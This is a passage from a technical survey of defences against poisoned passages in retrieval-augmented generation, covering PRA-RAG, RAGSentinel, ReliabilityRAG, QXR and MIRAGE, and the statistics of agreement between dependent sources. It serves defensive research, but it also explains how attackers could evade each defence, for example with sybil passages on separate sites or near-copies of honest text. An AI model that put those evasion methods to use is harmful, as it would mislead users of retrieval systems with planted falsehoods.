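The default test plants one passage among the eight, which leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean. These are the results for Mistral 7B under PoisonedRAG, with accuracy first and attack success second:

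| Method | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26% / 46% | 33% / 18% | 17% / 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% / 9% | 66% / 12% | 56% / 24% |
| PRA-RAG, text of the chosen group | 47% / 9% | 59% / 4% | 41% / 11% |
| PRA-RAG, averaged embedding | 62% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 37% / 3% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success on all three datasets, but RobustRAG answered more questions correctly. Its lead was largest on HotpotQA, at 19 percentage points, even though it read the passages one at a time. With Vicuna 7B, however, PRA-RAG was more accurate on all three datasets.

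In the third row of the table, a model that read the chosen group's text gave the attacker's answer on 11% of HotpotQA questions. This should almost never happen if the chosen group is always clean, so PRA-RAG probably chooses a group with the planted passage fairly often, and the averaging then hides much of the damage. Averaging may blur the false claim, or it may lead the model to rely more on its memory. The experiments include no test without retrieval, so they cannot separate these explanations.

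### The bound on displacement

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can move the chosen group's vector. Let c be the vector chosen from the clean list and c′ the one chosen after the attack. Suppose a ball of radius R around c still contains more than half of the groups after any attack with m planted passages. PRA-RAG picks the smallest ball that contains a majority, so the ball around c′ has a radius of at most R. Each ball contains more than half of the groups, so at least one group, w, must lie in both. It follows from the triangle inequality that

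d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, w) + d(w, c′) ≤ 2R

Finding the exact centre of the smallest ball would take too long, so the system considers only the groups' own vectors as centres. This can double the radius of the ball after the attack, and the limit becomes 3R.

R has to be large because the ball must contain enough groups to keep a majority after an attack. With N = 8, k = 3 and m = 1, one planted passage changes 21 of the 56 groups. The ball must therefore contain 50 groups before the attack to guarantee that a majority of 29 remains, and some of those 50 are far from the centre. Tan and colleagues report average limits under attack of 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have no direction in common, so a limit of 134 degrees excludes very little.

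Even a small limit would not certify the answer. "The Titanic sank in the Pacific" and "The Titanic sank in the North Atlantic" probably have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words, so an attack could replace one with the other while hardly moving the vector. The theorem also applies to the joined vector of the chosen group, but the model receives an average that the system calculates afterwards. Tan and colleagues give no limit for that average and no threshold below which the answer is safe.

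Lower limits seem to go with lower attack success, but not across models. Vicuna 7B had the highest limits, from 1.73 to 2.34 radians, and attack success of at most 4%. Qwen3 8B had limits of about 1 radian or less, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded against it on 9% of HotpotQA questions. The models use different embeddings, so their angles may not be comparable, but this also makes the limit less useful as a general measure of robustness.

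### The separability assumption in PRA-RAG

Tan and colleagues assume that a majority of the all-honest groups lie inside one ball and that every group with a planted passage lies outside a larger ball with the same centre. They call this condition mild, but also necessary for selecting a clean group. It is exactly the kind of assumption they earlier say they do not make, which they describe as "strict geometric separability" between clean and poisoned passages. They also say earlier that the method relies only on a majority of all-honest groups and works even when the embeddings are very close.

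The two statements are compatible only if they refer to different results. The limit on displacement follows from counting and the triangle inequality, so it does not need separability, but the chosen group can still contain planted passages. The claim that PRA-RAG selects a clean group needs separability, and the majority condition cannot replace it. A planted passage whose embedding lies in the middle of the honest ones could make a group that contains it the most central, even if most groups are clean.

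The condition is also hard to meet. When k = 3, a group with one planted passage shares its other two passages with several all-honest groups, but it must lie farther from the centre than most of them. An attacker could make this unlikely by copying an honest passage and changing only the name of the ocean.

The theory does not cover some of the good results. In one series of tests, Tan and colleagues planted four passages among 20. With k = 3, only 560 of the 1,140 groups are clean, just under half, and with k = 5 the share falls to 28%. Attack success was still between 0% and 3%, which the majority condition cannot explain. Tan and colleagues also report displacement limits for these tests, although their theorem does not apply to them.

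For longer lists, PRA-RAG saves time by sampling 200 groups instead of using all of them. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the sampled radius is unlikely to be larger than the true one. A safety limit needs the opposite guarantee, because a radius that is too small gives a limit that is too low. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out an underestimate without further assumptions, but the limits they measured with sampling were typically within 3% of those from full calculation.

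### RAGSentinel

RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, also looks for a majority in embedding space, but it scores individual passages and forms no groups. It uses a separate encoder, which need not be related to the model that writes the answer:

1. The system runs the encoder on the question alone, and then on the question with each passage. The difference between the two results is the passage's shift, a measure of how the passage changes the encoder's internal state.
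2. It keeps the dimensions that respond most strongly, shortens unusually long shifts and subtracts the average shift. This last step removes what the passages have in common, which is mainly their topic. What is left of each shift is called its residual.
3. It finds the geometric median of the residuals and uses it as an anchor. Each passage receives a score that combines its angle from the anchor with its average distance from its nearest neighbours.
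4. It discards passages with high scores and gives the model at most half of the list (five passages out of ten), starting with the lowest scores.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals. An average minimises the total squared distance, so one distant passage can shift it a long way. Every passage pulls equally hard on the geometric median regardless of distance, so a minority has limited influence. When Quan and colleagues replaced the median with an average, PoisonedRAG's success rate rose from 4% to 8% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 13% on MS MARCO, but stayed at 9% on HotpotQA.

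RAGSentinel treats agreement among passages as a sign that they are trustworthy, while GuardRAG treats a tight cluster as a sign of an attack. If retrieval returned six similar planted passages and four honest ones, RAGSentinel would probably keep the planted ones.

### What RAGSentinel certifies

The theorem for RAGSentinel states that, under three main assumptions, the model will receive exactly half of the passages in the list (rounded up), all of them honest. Planted passages must be a minority. The residuals of the honest passages must be close together and share a clear direction. Every planted residual must point in a sufficiently different direction from every honest one. The theorem also includes a numerical condition to ensure that the gap between honest and planted scores is wide enough.

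A context without planted passages can still be unhelpful. For a HotpotQA question about which network broadcast an episode of a sitcom, the highest-scoring passage described an educational video about teenage love. The system still answered correctly because other passages in the context named the network.

The second assumption conflicts with the method's own preprocessing. Once the system has subtracted the average, the residuals add up to zero, so the honest ones must exactly cancel the planted ones:

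sum of honest residuals = − (sum of planted residuals)

If nothing is planted, the honest residuals average zero, so they have no shared direction. With one planted passage in ten, the honest average points directly away from the planted residual and is one ninth as long. The theorem requires this average to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest residuals, so the planted residual must be more than 11.25 times as long as that distance (9 × 1.25). This could happen only if the honest passages had almost identical effects on the encoder, but real search results usually include some barely relevant passages.

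One published example fails the theorem's conditions in another way. The theorem covers only cases in which every honest passage scores better than every planted one. For a question about the age at which people can withdraw money from a US retirement account, two honest pages that listed questions without answers scored 1.92 and 1.95, worse than one of the two planted passages, at 1.84. The filter removed all four passages, and the answer was still correct. Scores in another example reach 3.96, although the published formula averages two quantities that cannot exceed 2, so the examples must use a different scale or version of the formula.

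### RAGSentinel's results

With one planted passage in ten and Mistral 7B, RAGSentinel reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. RobustRAG reduced it to 11%, 30% and 3%, respectively. RobustRAG was more accurate than RAGSentinel on Natural Questions (69% against 63%) and MS MARCO (87% against 77%), but less accurate on HotpotQA (57% against 63%). RAGSentinel had a clearer advantage when two different attacks planted one passage each. Across all models and datasets, these attacks succeeded on 3% to 12% of questions with RAGSentinel and on 7% to 52% with RobustRAG.

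RAGSentinel lowers accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on clean lists fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. The losses were smaller with the other two models. RAGSentinel always discards at least half of a ten-passage list, which may remove one of the two passages that a HotpotQA question needs.

Quan and colleagues also increased the number of planted passages. As a check on the subtraction step, they tried a version that subtracts the average of the honest passages only. A real system could not do this, because it does not know which passages are honest. These are averages over the three datasets, with accuracy first and attack success second:

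| Planted passages among ten | RAGSentinel | Version that subtracts the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% / 6% | 69% / 5% |
| 2 | 61% / 12% | 62% / 10% |
| 3 | 53% / 22% | 55% / 19% |
| 4 | 44% / 36% | 46% / 33% |

The small differences between the columns suggest that planted passages do little harm through their effect on the average. Subtracting the honest average makes the honest residuals average exactly zero, which completely breaks the theorem's second assumption. But the filter still did slightly better this way, so the theorem does not seem to explain why the filter works.

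Planted passages are a minority in every row of the table, yet attack success rises from 6% to 36%. A majority of honest passages is therefore not enough to protect RAGSentinel. The honest passages must also resemble each other more than they resemble the planted ones, which is hard to ensure when several are only loosely related to the question.

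## Testing passages for contradiction and support

Two passages can have similar embeddings and still disagree, so a contradiction test compares the statements themselves. A support test counts how many separate origins back a claim.

### ReliabilityRAG

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest group of passages that do not contradict one another. Three of the six authors had also worked on RobustRAG. The method has five steps:

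1. As in RobustRAG, the language model answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports or contradicts another, compares every two answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the system marks the pair.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between every marked pair. It then finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
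4. If several sets tie for largest, the system prefers the one with the higher search ranks. For example, passages 1, 2 and 3 beat passages 1, 2 and 5.
5. The model reads the chosen passages together and answers the question.

Because the model reads whole passages at the end, the method can produce long answers, which RobustRAG's keyword method handles badly. Checking every subset is feasible for short lists of passages. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor checks in milliseconds.

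### The Titanic list with four and six attack passages

Suppose first that the attacker has four of the ten passages. Each of the four Pacific answers contradicts each of the six North Atlantic ones, which gives 24 lines. A set without contradictions can't contain both answers, so the largest such set is the six honest passages, and the model writes the final answer without reading the attacker's text.

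With six attack passages and four honest ones, there are again 24 lines, but the largest set is now the six Pacific passages, so the model receives only those. This is worse than having no defence, because an undefended model would also have received the four passages with the correct answer.

If each set has five passages, the set containing the top-ranked passage wins. This tie-break helps only if attackers find it hard to get a passage ranked first. In a system like the one Zou and colleagues attacked, where planted passages took nearly all the top places, the attacker's set would usually win.

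As with voting, only honest passages that contain an answer count. If three of the six honest passages do not say where the ship sank, four attack passages are enough to win because they outnumber the three that do.

### What ReliabilityRAG guarantees

The chosen set consists of exactly the honest passages if the NLI model makes no mistakes, fewer than half of the passages are planted, and the honest passages all answer the question and agree with each other. As in the Titanic example, a set with a planted passage cannot include an honest one. If m of the N passages are planted, such a set has at most m members, which is fewer than the N − m honest passages.

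A second theorem allows for mistakes. Let ε₁ be the probability that the NLI model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. There are h = N − m honest passages, and m is at most N/5. In a long enough list, a planted passage is then very unlikely to enter the chosen set if

ε₁ < μ/h and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)h − 1) / ((1 + δ)e · h)

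Here μ is a constant below ½, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. With μ = ¼ and ten passages, two of them planted, the condition allows the NLI model to raise false alarms on about 3% of honest pairs and miss up to about 23% of real contradictions. With 50 passages, ten of them planted, the limit on false alarms falls to about 0.6%, so longer lists need a more accurate NLI model. The model used in the experiments mislabelled about 9% of pairs on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult test. These figures combine all kinds of error, so they don't show whether the condition holds.

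The theorem gives no probability for a list of ten passages, so Shen and colleagues simulated short lists. They assumed a contradiction test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Planted passages almost never entered the chosen set until there were more than about three in a list of ten, or seven in a list of twenty.

The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. A planted passage that yields the answer "the Pacific or the North Atlantic" breaks this assumption. If the NLI model finds no contradiction between that answer and one honest answer, it will probably find none with the other honest answers either.

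### Sampling from longer lists

For lists of 50 or more passages, ReliabilityRAG draws T groups of k passages at random, with higher-ranked passages more likely to be drawn. The model answers from each group, and the system applies the contradiction test to the T answers instead of the N passages. The experiments used 20 groups of two and gave the passage at rank i a weight proportional to 0.9^(i − 1). In a list of 50, the top passage has about 10% of the total weight, the 25th has 0.8% and the last has 0.06%.

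If the planted passages hold a share η of the weight, a group is free of them with probability p = (1 − η)^k. When p is above one half, the probability that clean groups fail to form a majority is at most

exp(−2T(p − ½)²)

With η = 0.1, k = 2 and T = 20, p is 0.81 and the bound is 2.1%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the system then returns a robust answer at least 97.86% of the time.

The defense looks much less secure in their own experiment with these settings. With one planted passage at rank 1, where it holds about 10% of the weight, that passage was in the final selection for 61% of RealtimeQA questions. One likely reason is that many clean groups contain no answer and drop out, which raises the attacker's share of the rest. The model may also answer correctly from a group that includes the planted passage, and the system then keeps the whole group. Accuracy was 55%, compared with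 72% when the planted passage was at rank 50.

The team also tried planted text that led the model to name both the correct and the false answer. At rank 1, the planted passage reached the final selection for 72% of questions, up from 61%, but accuracy did not fall. The model usually gave the answer that the other passages shared. This was the only attack they designed against the contradiction test, and they say other attacks need study, including passages whose meaning changes when they are read alongside others.

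### Test results for ReliabilityRAG

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with one planted passage among ten. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the scores with the planted passage at rank 1 and rank 10. Scores for the two question sets are accuracy, and GPT-4o graded the biographies out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 / 45 / 55 | 67 / 59 / 64 | 81 / 75 / 73 |
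| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 67 / 68 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 61 / 61 / 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66 / 64 / 66 | 80 / 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and its lead over RobustRAG was largest on the biographies. But on TriviaQA, another question set, it scored 60% when the planted passage was at rank 1, compared with 66% for AstuteRAG, a method that also uses the model's own knowledge.

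Before testing several planted passages at once, the team altered the passage lists. Only 26% of the original passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA contained the correct answer. The team replaced the rest with reworded versions of the passages that contained the answer. With four planted passages in ten, ReliabilityRAG then answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. The original lists would often have had only two or three useful honest passages against the four planted ones. Adding reworded copies also gave the honest side much the same advantage an attacker gets from sybil passages.

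Another experiment raises doubts about how much the contradiction test contributes. Shen and colleagues reversed the NLI model's outputs at random, up to half of the time, which makes the graph pure noise. At that extreme, with Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA and a planted instruction at rank 10, accuracy was 51%, compared with 60% for the intact system and 12% for ordinary RAG. In lists of 50 with the instruction at rank 50, the figures were 65%, 72% and 9%. Shen and colleagues present this as graceful degradation, but it also means that most of the protection in these tests came from other parts of the method, such as dropping passages without an answer, reading fewer passages and favouring high ranks.

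The value of the ranks is also uncertain. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making high ranks difficult to fake. But their experiments used a model to rerank Google's results by relevance, and attackers can write passages that such a model will rank highly. They acknowledge that search rank may not apply to company files or social media, where they suggest using the author's seniority or the date of the last update instead.

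### Why testing pairs is not enough

Consider three claims about a firm:

- The firm has 100 staff.
- 60 of them work only in Paris.
- 55 of them work only in Lyon.

Any two of these passages can be true together, but all three cannot, because 60 and 55 add up to 115. A graph of pairwise contradictions would therefore have no edges, and ReliabilityRAG would keep all three.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets exist in many sizes. Its construction amounts to placing guests in too few rooms. Suppose four guests share a house with three bedrooms, and six claims each state that a different pair of guests sleeps in separate rooms. Any five of these claims can be true together, but all six cannot. Testing the claims in groups of up to five would therefore miss the conflict.

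### Finding a joint conflict without testing every subset

Checking every subset of a list of 30 claims for consistency would take more than a billion tests. QXR, a method by He and colleagues, finds a conflict with far fewer. It repeatedly splits the list and uses a language model to test whether sets of claims are consistent, to narrow the search to a minimal conflict. This is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed.

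Suppose the claims about the firm are the first, fourth and seventh in a list of eight, and the other five are harmless:

1. The model judges the whole list inconsistent, so QXR splits it into claims 1–4 and 5–8.
2. Each half is consistent by itself, so the conflict must span both. QXR keeps claims 5–8 in view while it splits and tests claims 1–4, which leaves claims 1 and 4.
3. It then keeps claims 1 and 4 in view while it narrows down claims 5–8, which leaves claim 7.
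4. It deletes one claim from the conflict and checks the remaining list again, repeating the search until the model finds no more conflicts.

The number of tests needed to find a conflict of k claims in a list of N grows in proportion to k · log N, assuming the model judges every set correctly.

The search locates the conflict but cannot identify which claim is false. If an attacker had planted the Paris figure, deleting the Lyon figure would restore consistency just as well. He and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty for deleting claims from unreliable sources, which again requires judging the sources. They also aim to keep as many consistent claims as possible, which favours a majority. On the Titanic list with six Pacific passages, the smallest repair deletes the four correct ones.

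They tested QXR on RAMDocs, a benchmark of questions whose retrieved passages conflict, with 30 claims and ten annotated conflicts per question. The direct method asks the same model once for the largest consistent subset. Precision is the share of the kept claims that belong in the correct subset, and recall is the share of that subset that the method keeps:

| Model | Direct, precision / recall | QXR, precision / recall |
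|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% / 64% | 90% / 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85% / 84% | 85% / 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 58% | 93% / 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% / 81% | 89% / 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% / 82% | 86% / 95% |

QXR kept more of the valid claims with every model, but with the last three models it also kept more claims that it should have deleted. With Sonnet, such claims rose from about 4% of the kept claims to 11%. That trade-off may suit summarising documents, but a defence against planted passages needs high precision more than high recall.

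The experiments also provide little evidence about conflicts like the one over staff numbers. In VitaminC, one of the two other datasets, every conflict was a pair. Conflicts in the other, FEVER, could involve several pieces of evidence. On FEVER, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly better with the direct method.

### How well language models detect joint conflicts

Models have quickly become better at detecting contradictions in short logical puzzles. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of the sets, DeepSeek R1 in 58%, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in 99%. Long inputs remain harder, at least for open-weight models, which often missed a contradiction within a long chain of statements in *The Logic Chain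 Breaking Point* (2026). The larger reasoning models did better, but none reached the study's reliability threshold of 95%.

Conflicts in ordinary prose may be harder still to detect. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested older models on document sets with invented contradictions. The best, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, was right 95% of the time when it reported a contradiction but found only 57% of the contradictions. The models found conflicts between two documents more easily than conflicts that needed three. For example, three documents conflict if one says that a family always spends winter holidays in the tropics, another says that they ski every winter, and the third says that they take only one holiday a year.

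Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40 such three-document conflicts. Gokul and colleagues take this as evidence that the conflicts are subtle, but some of the labels may be wrong. The three documents in one published example can all be true. Two describe a man as a passionate artist in identical words, and the third says that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit.

### Support thresholds

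A contradiction test accepts a false claim if nothing in the list opposes it. With a support threshold, the system also requires at least k separate origins to support a claim before accepting it.

With k = 2, a single planted passage can no longer introduce a false claim. This holds even for attacks like CorruptRAG, if the system removes the unsupported text before the model reads it. But an attacker can still meet the threshold by planting k sybil passages on k sites that the system counts as separate.

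In the original Titanic list, two websites support the Pacific and three support the North Atlantic. With k = 2, both claims pass, and the system still has to choose between them. With k = 3, only the North Atlantic passes, but the Pacific would pass too if the attacker put the story on one more site.

A fixed threshold of supporting sites can be easier for an attacker to meet than a majority vote. If twenty honest sites give the correct location, an attacker needs 21 sites for a majority but only three to meet a threshold of three. The threshold therefore works best alongside a contradiction test, which would compare the three sites' claim with that of the twenty honest sites.

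The threshold also rejects true claims that have only one source. The founding date of a small firm may appear only on its own website, and a news story may at first come from a single reporter. Even for benchmark questions, the rates Shen and colleagues measured imply that, on average, two or three passages in a list of ten contain the correct answer. Some of those may share an origin, so a threshold of three would reject many correct answers.

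### MIRAGE

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, combine contradiction and support in a graph of individual claims. The method is for long answers, where one passage may contain both true and false sentences:

1. The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. An NLI model compares claims from different passages if they share enough words, and marks them as supporting or contradicting each other.
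2. For up to eight leading claims, the system searches for evidence against them.
3. It gives each claim c a score, in which n(c) is the number of claims that support it, trust is a fixed rating of the web domain, and r is the relevance of the passage: s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + 0.5 · trust + 0.3 · r.
4. It deletes claims one at a time as long as this raises the total, which is the sum of the scores plus the supporting links minus the contradicting ones.
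5. It checks that the remaining claims come from at least two domains and that no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions. If so, the model writes an answer from these claims. Otherwise it ignores the passages and answers from memory.

The two-domain rule is weaker than a support threshold because it applies to the whole set of claims rather than to each one. In a worked example about Alan Turing, MIRAGE keeps a claim from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that no other passage supports. That claim is true, but MIRAGE could also keep a false one if nothing contradicted it.

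Claim scores count supporting claims from other passages, even passages on the same site. In the Titanic list, suppose each passage contributes one claim, all are equally relevant, and the NLI model judges them all correctly. Each Pacific claim then has five supporting claims and each North Atlantic claim has three. The Pacific claims score slightly higher, at about 2.2 against 2.1, even if the honest sites have MIRAGE's highest trust rating and the attacker's sites have its lowest.

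Deleting a correct claim removes six contradictions but loses three supporting links and the claim's score of 2.1, so the total rises. Deleting a Pacific claim removes four contradictions but loses five supporting links and a score of 2.2, so the total falls. MIRAGE would therefore delete all four correct claims. The remaining six claims come from two domains and do not contradict each other, so they pass the final check. Finding counter-evidence against every Pacific claim would not change the outcome.

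Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the retrieved passages to add errors. These are its scores as the answering model, on a measure of how many factual statements in an answer a separate checker could verify:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85% | 88% |
| Half with errors | 54% | 83% |
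| All with errors | 40% | 78% |

The model scored 76% without any retrieval, so MIRAGE's 78% in the last row comes almost entirely from falling back on memory, as Eletter and colleagues acknowledge. The 83% in the middle row is stronger evidence for the graph because it is clearly higher than the 76% from memory alone.

These errors were much easier to catch than a coordinated attack. The generator altered each passage separately, so the false claims were unlikely to support each other, whereas sybil passages repeat the same claim. Eletter and colleagues say that their method may treat misinformation repeated across sources as trustworthy.

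The two-domain rule may also have helped for an unintended reason. Removing it lowered the score in the last row from 78% to 57%, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it only to 74%. MIRAGE labels a passage's domain "unknown" if the passage has no web address, and the instructions for writing the false passages forbade web addresses. If the altered passages also lost the addresses of the originals, they would all have counted as one domain and failed the rule.

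### Questions with several correct answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer. If someone asks who directed *Titanic*, seven passages might name James Cameron, who directed the 1997 film, and three might name Jean Negulesco, who directed the 1953 film. An NLI model will probably mark the two names as contradictory. ReliabilityRAG would then keep the seven passages and delete the other three, which are also correct.

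The passages themselves may not conflict, since each can identify the film it is about. The conflict appears when the model reduces them to short answers, and ReliabilityRAG's prompt for factual questions limits the model to keywords. MIRAGE compares full sentences, which can keep the year, but only if it is in the same sentence as the name.

On ambiguous questions, Shen et al.'s method favours the view with the most passages and uses rank only when the largest sets tie, although they say it favours the view of the highest-ranked passages. He et al. warn that deleting claims for consistency can suppress valid minority evidence. Their scoring on RAMDocs treats passages with incompatible answers as conflicts, so on a question with two correct answers it could reward a method for deleting one of them.

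Shen and colleagues propose looking for several large, highly ranked sets instead of keeping only one. The system could then summarise each view or ask the user which film they meant. This would help with the two directors, but an attacker could also exploit it. A few Pacific passages could form a separate set, and the system might report the Pacific as a second view of where the ship sank. A support threshold for each set would exclude the weakest attempts. An attacker whose passages met the threshold would get the false answer listed beside the true one, which is a smaller gain than replacing the true answer.

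## Why agreement between dependent sources proves little

Votes, consensus tests and support thresholds all rely on agreement as a sign of truth. The classic argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every source gives the right one with the same probability p, and the sources err independently. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single source, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of sources grows.

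If each independent source is right with probability p = 0.7, a majority is right 78% of the time with three sources, 92% with 11, and 97% with 21. But if p = 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, as in RA-RAG's benchmark, because independent sources that are wrong will rarely give the same wrong answer.

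RobustRAG's certificates do not require the passages' errors to be independent, because they only limit how far m planted passages can change the result. But anyone who believes an answer because many passages support it is assuming that those errors are independent.

### Voters who share one body of evidence

Jurors in a trial all hear the same witnesses and see the same documents. In 2004, Franz Dietrich and Christian List modelled this by letting the truth influence the votes only through the shared evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) reports that in their model a larger jury no longer guarantees near-certainty, and the evidence can mislead even the most competent jurors.

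Suppose several readers rely on one record that points to the truth 80% of the time, and each reader interprets it correctly five times out of six. A single reader is then right 70% of the time, as in the example above. But a majority of 21 readers is right only 80% of the time, compared with 97% for 21 independent sources, because adding readers reduces the effect of individual misreadings but not of errors in the record.

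Retrieved passages often resemble these jurors. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al., 2009) mentions an obituary of Steve Jobs that went out to thousands of corporate clients in August 2008, three years before he died. Many pages could have repeated it, and all would have relied on the same mistake. A network that posts the same story on many sites creates this kind of agreement deliberately.

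Dependence can also arise when the system reads the passages. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG use the same language model to answer from each passage, so the model can repeat a misreading across passages. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a related limit for AI agents that all work from the same fixed representation of the data. Unless that representation determines the answer, adding agents cannot eliminate all error, and no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a false one.

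Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that a model is more easily persuaded of a wrong answer if it already assigns that answer a high probability. An attacker who chose such an answer would probably benefit each time the model read a document separately.

### The effective number of sources

The correlation ρ measures how far the errors of two sources move together, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity with error variance v, and every pair has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

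v · (1 + ρ(n − 1)) / n

An average of n_eff independent sources would have a variance of v / n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Survey statisticians use the same correction, because people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so tell a pollster less than the same number of people from all over the country. The table shows how quickly the effective number shrinks:

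| Correlation ρ | Six passages count as | Four passages count as | Limit for any number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

If the six Pacific passages in the Titanic list have a correlation of 0.9 and the four North Atlantic ones have a correlation of 0.3, the correct answer leads by about 2.1 effective passages to 1.1. It would still lead with a thousand more Pacific passages, because at a correlation of 0.9 their effective number cannot exceed 1.11.

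The correction also makes honest passages count for less when they share a source. If the four North Atlantic passages all copy one encyclopedia, their correlation may also be 0.9, and the result is almost a tie. The correction removes the attacker's advantage in numbers, but it favours the honest side only if the honest passages are more independent than the planted ones. That is far from certain, because many sites take well-known facts from the same few reference works.

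Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed, all sources are equally precise, and every pair has the same correlation. In that model, ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. A retrieved list rarely fits this model. Two passages may be copies of the same text, a third may be partly based on it, and a fourth may be independent.

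The formula is also meant for numerical estimates, whereas the name of an ocean is a category. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are each 65% reliable. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overstates the evidence in this case.

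Estimating ρ is a more serious difficulty. It measures how errors correlate across many questions, but a retrieved list contains each passage's answer to only one. An operator could estimate ρ from past questions, but not for new sites, which have no record of answers. RA-RAG's reliability estimates have the same problem.

### What the text of two agreeing reports cannot show

Bara proves that no rule can solve this problem from the reports alone. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the outset. Two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say yes. If one copies the other, it adds nothing, and the right level of confidence is 0.70. If their errors are independent, the right level is

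p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845

The reports can be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same confidence in both. That confidence will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. This holds even though the rule is given the exact reliability of each report, which a real system would not have.

The gap can be much wider in a longer list. In a version of the Titanic question with ten passages, the two oceans are equally likely at the start, each passage is 70% reliable, and six passages support the Pacific while four support the other ocean. If all ten are independent, the probability that the answer is the Pacific is about 84%. If the six Pacific passages copy one text and the other four are independent, the probability is about 7%.

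Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, state that a system cannot always recover the correct grouping by origin from the text alone if identical texts can have different groupings. They also point out that the grouping depends on the claim. Two articles may take one measurement from the same laboratory but obtain their other facts independently, so a single origin label per article can be right for one claim and wrong for another.

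### Bara's experiments

Bara also measured how much damage a false assumption of independence does. In each trial, a small language model had to work out a fictional company's quarterly revenue from three figures in a memo. These figures led to a total somewhat above or below the true revenue. A statistical rule then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

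With one report, the interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 trials. With 32 reports on the same memo, a rule that treated them as independent gave much narrower intervals, which contained the true revenue in only 26.3% of trials. A rule that accounted for the shared memo kept this percentage, called coverage, between 85% and 94%.

To check whether the number of reports was itself the cause, Bara fixed it at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the rule that assumed independence had 40.0% coverage. With 16 memos and one report on each, both rules had 92.7% coverage.

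Allowing for the shared memo did not fully restore coverage because the model tended to repeat its own reading errors. Moving from one reading to 32 reduced the variance of the average report's error by only 18%, compared with about 65% if the reading errors had been independent. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.72. A rule that included this correlation had coverage of 94.0% to 95.3%. He decided to try this rule after the simpler one had failed, but estimated the correlation from separate trials.

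Together, the shared memo and the repeated errors imply a correlation of about 0.81 between reports, so 32 readings of a memo count as only about 1.2 independent ones. Reading errors should be less correlated when a RAG system reads ten different passages than when a model reads one memo 32 times. The experiments also used only one main model and one kind of document.

Another test examined a filter that groups reports with similar wording. Four reports came from either one memo or four, and a program gave them explanations worded either similarly or differently. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups the filter found by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

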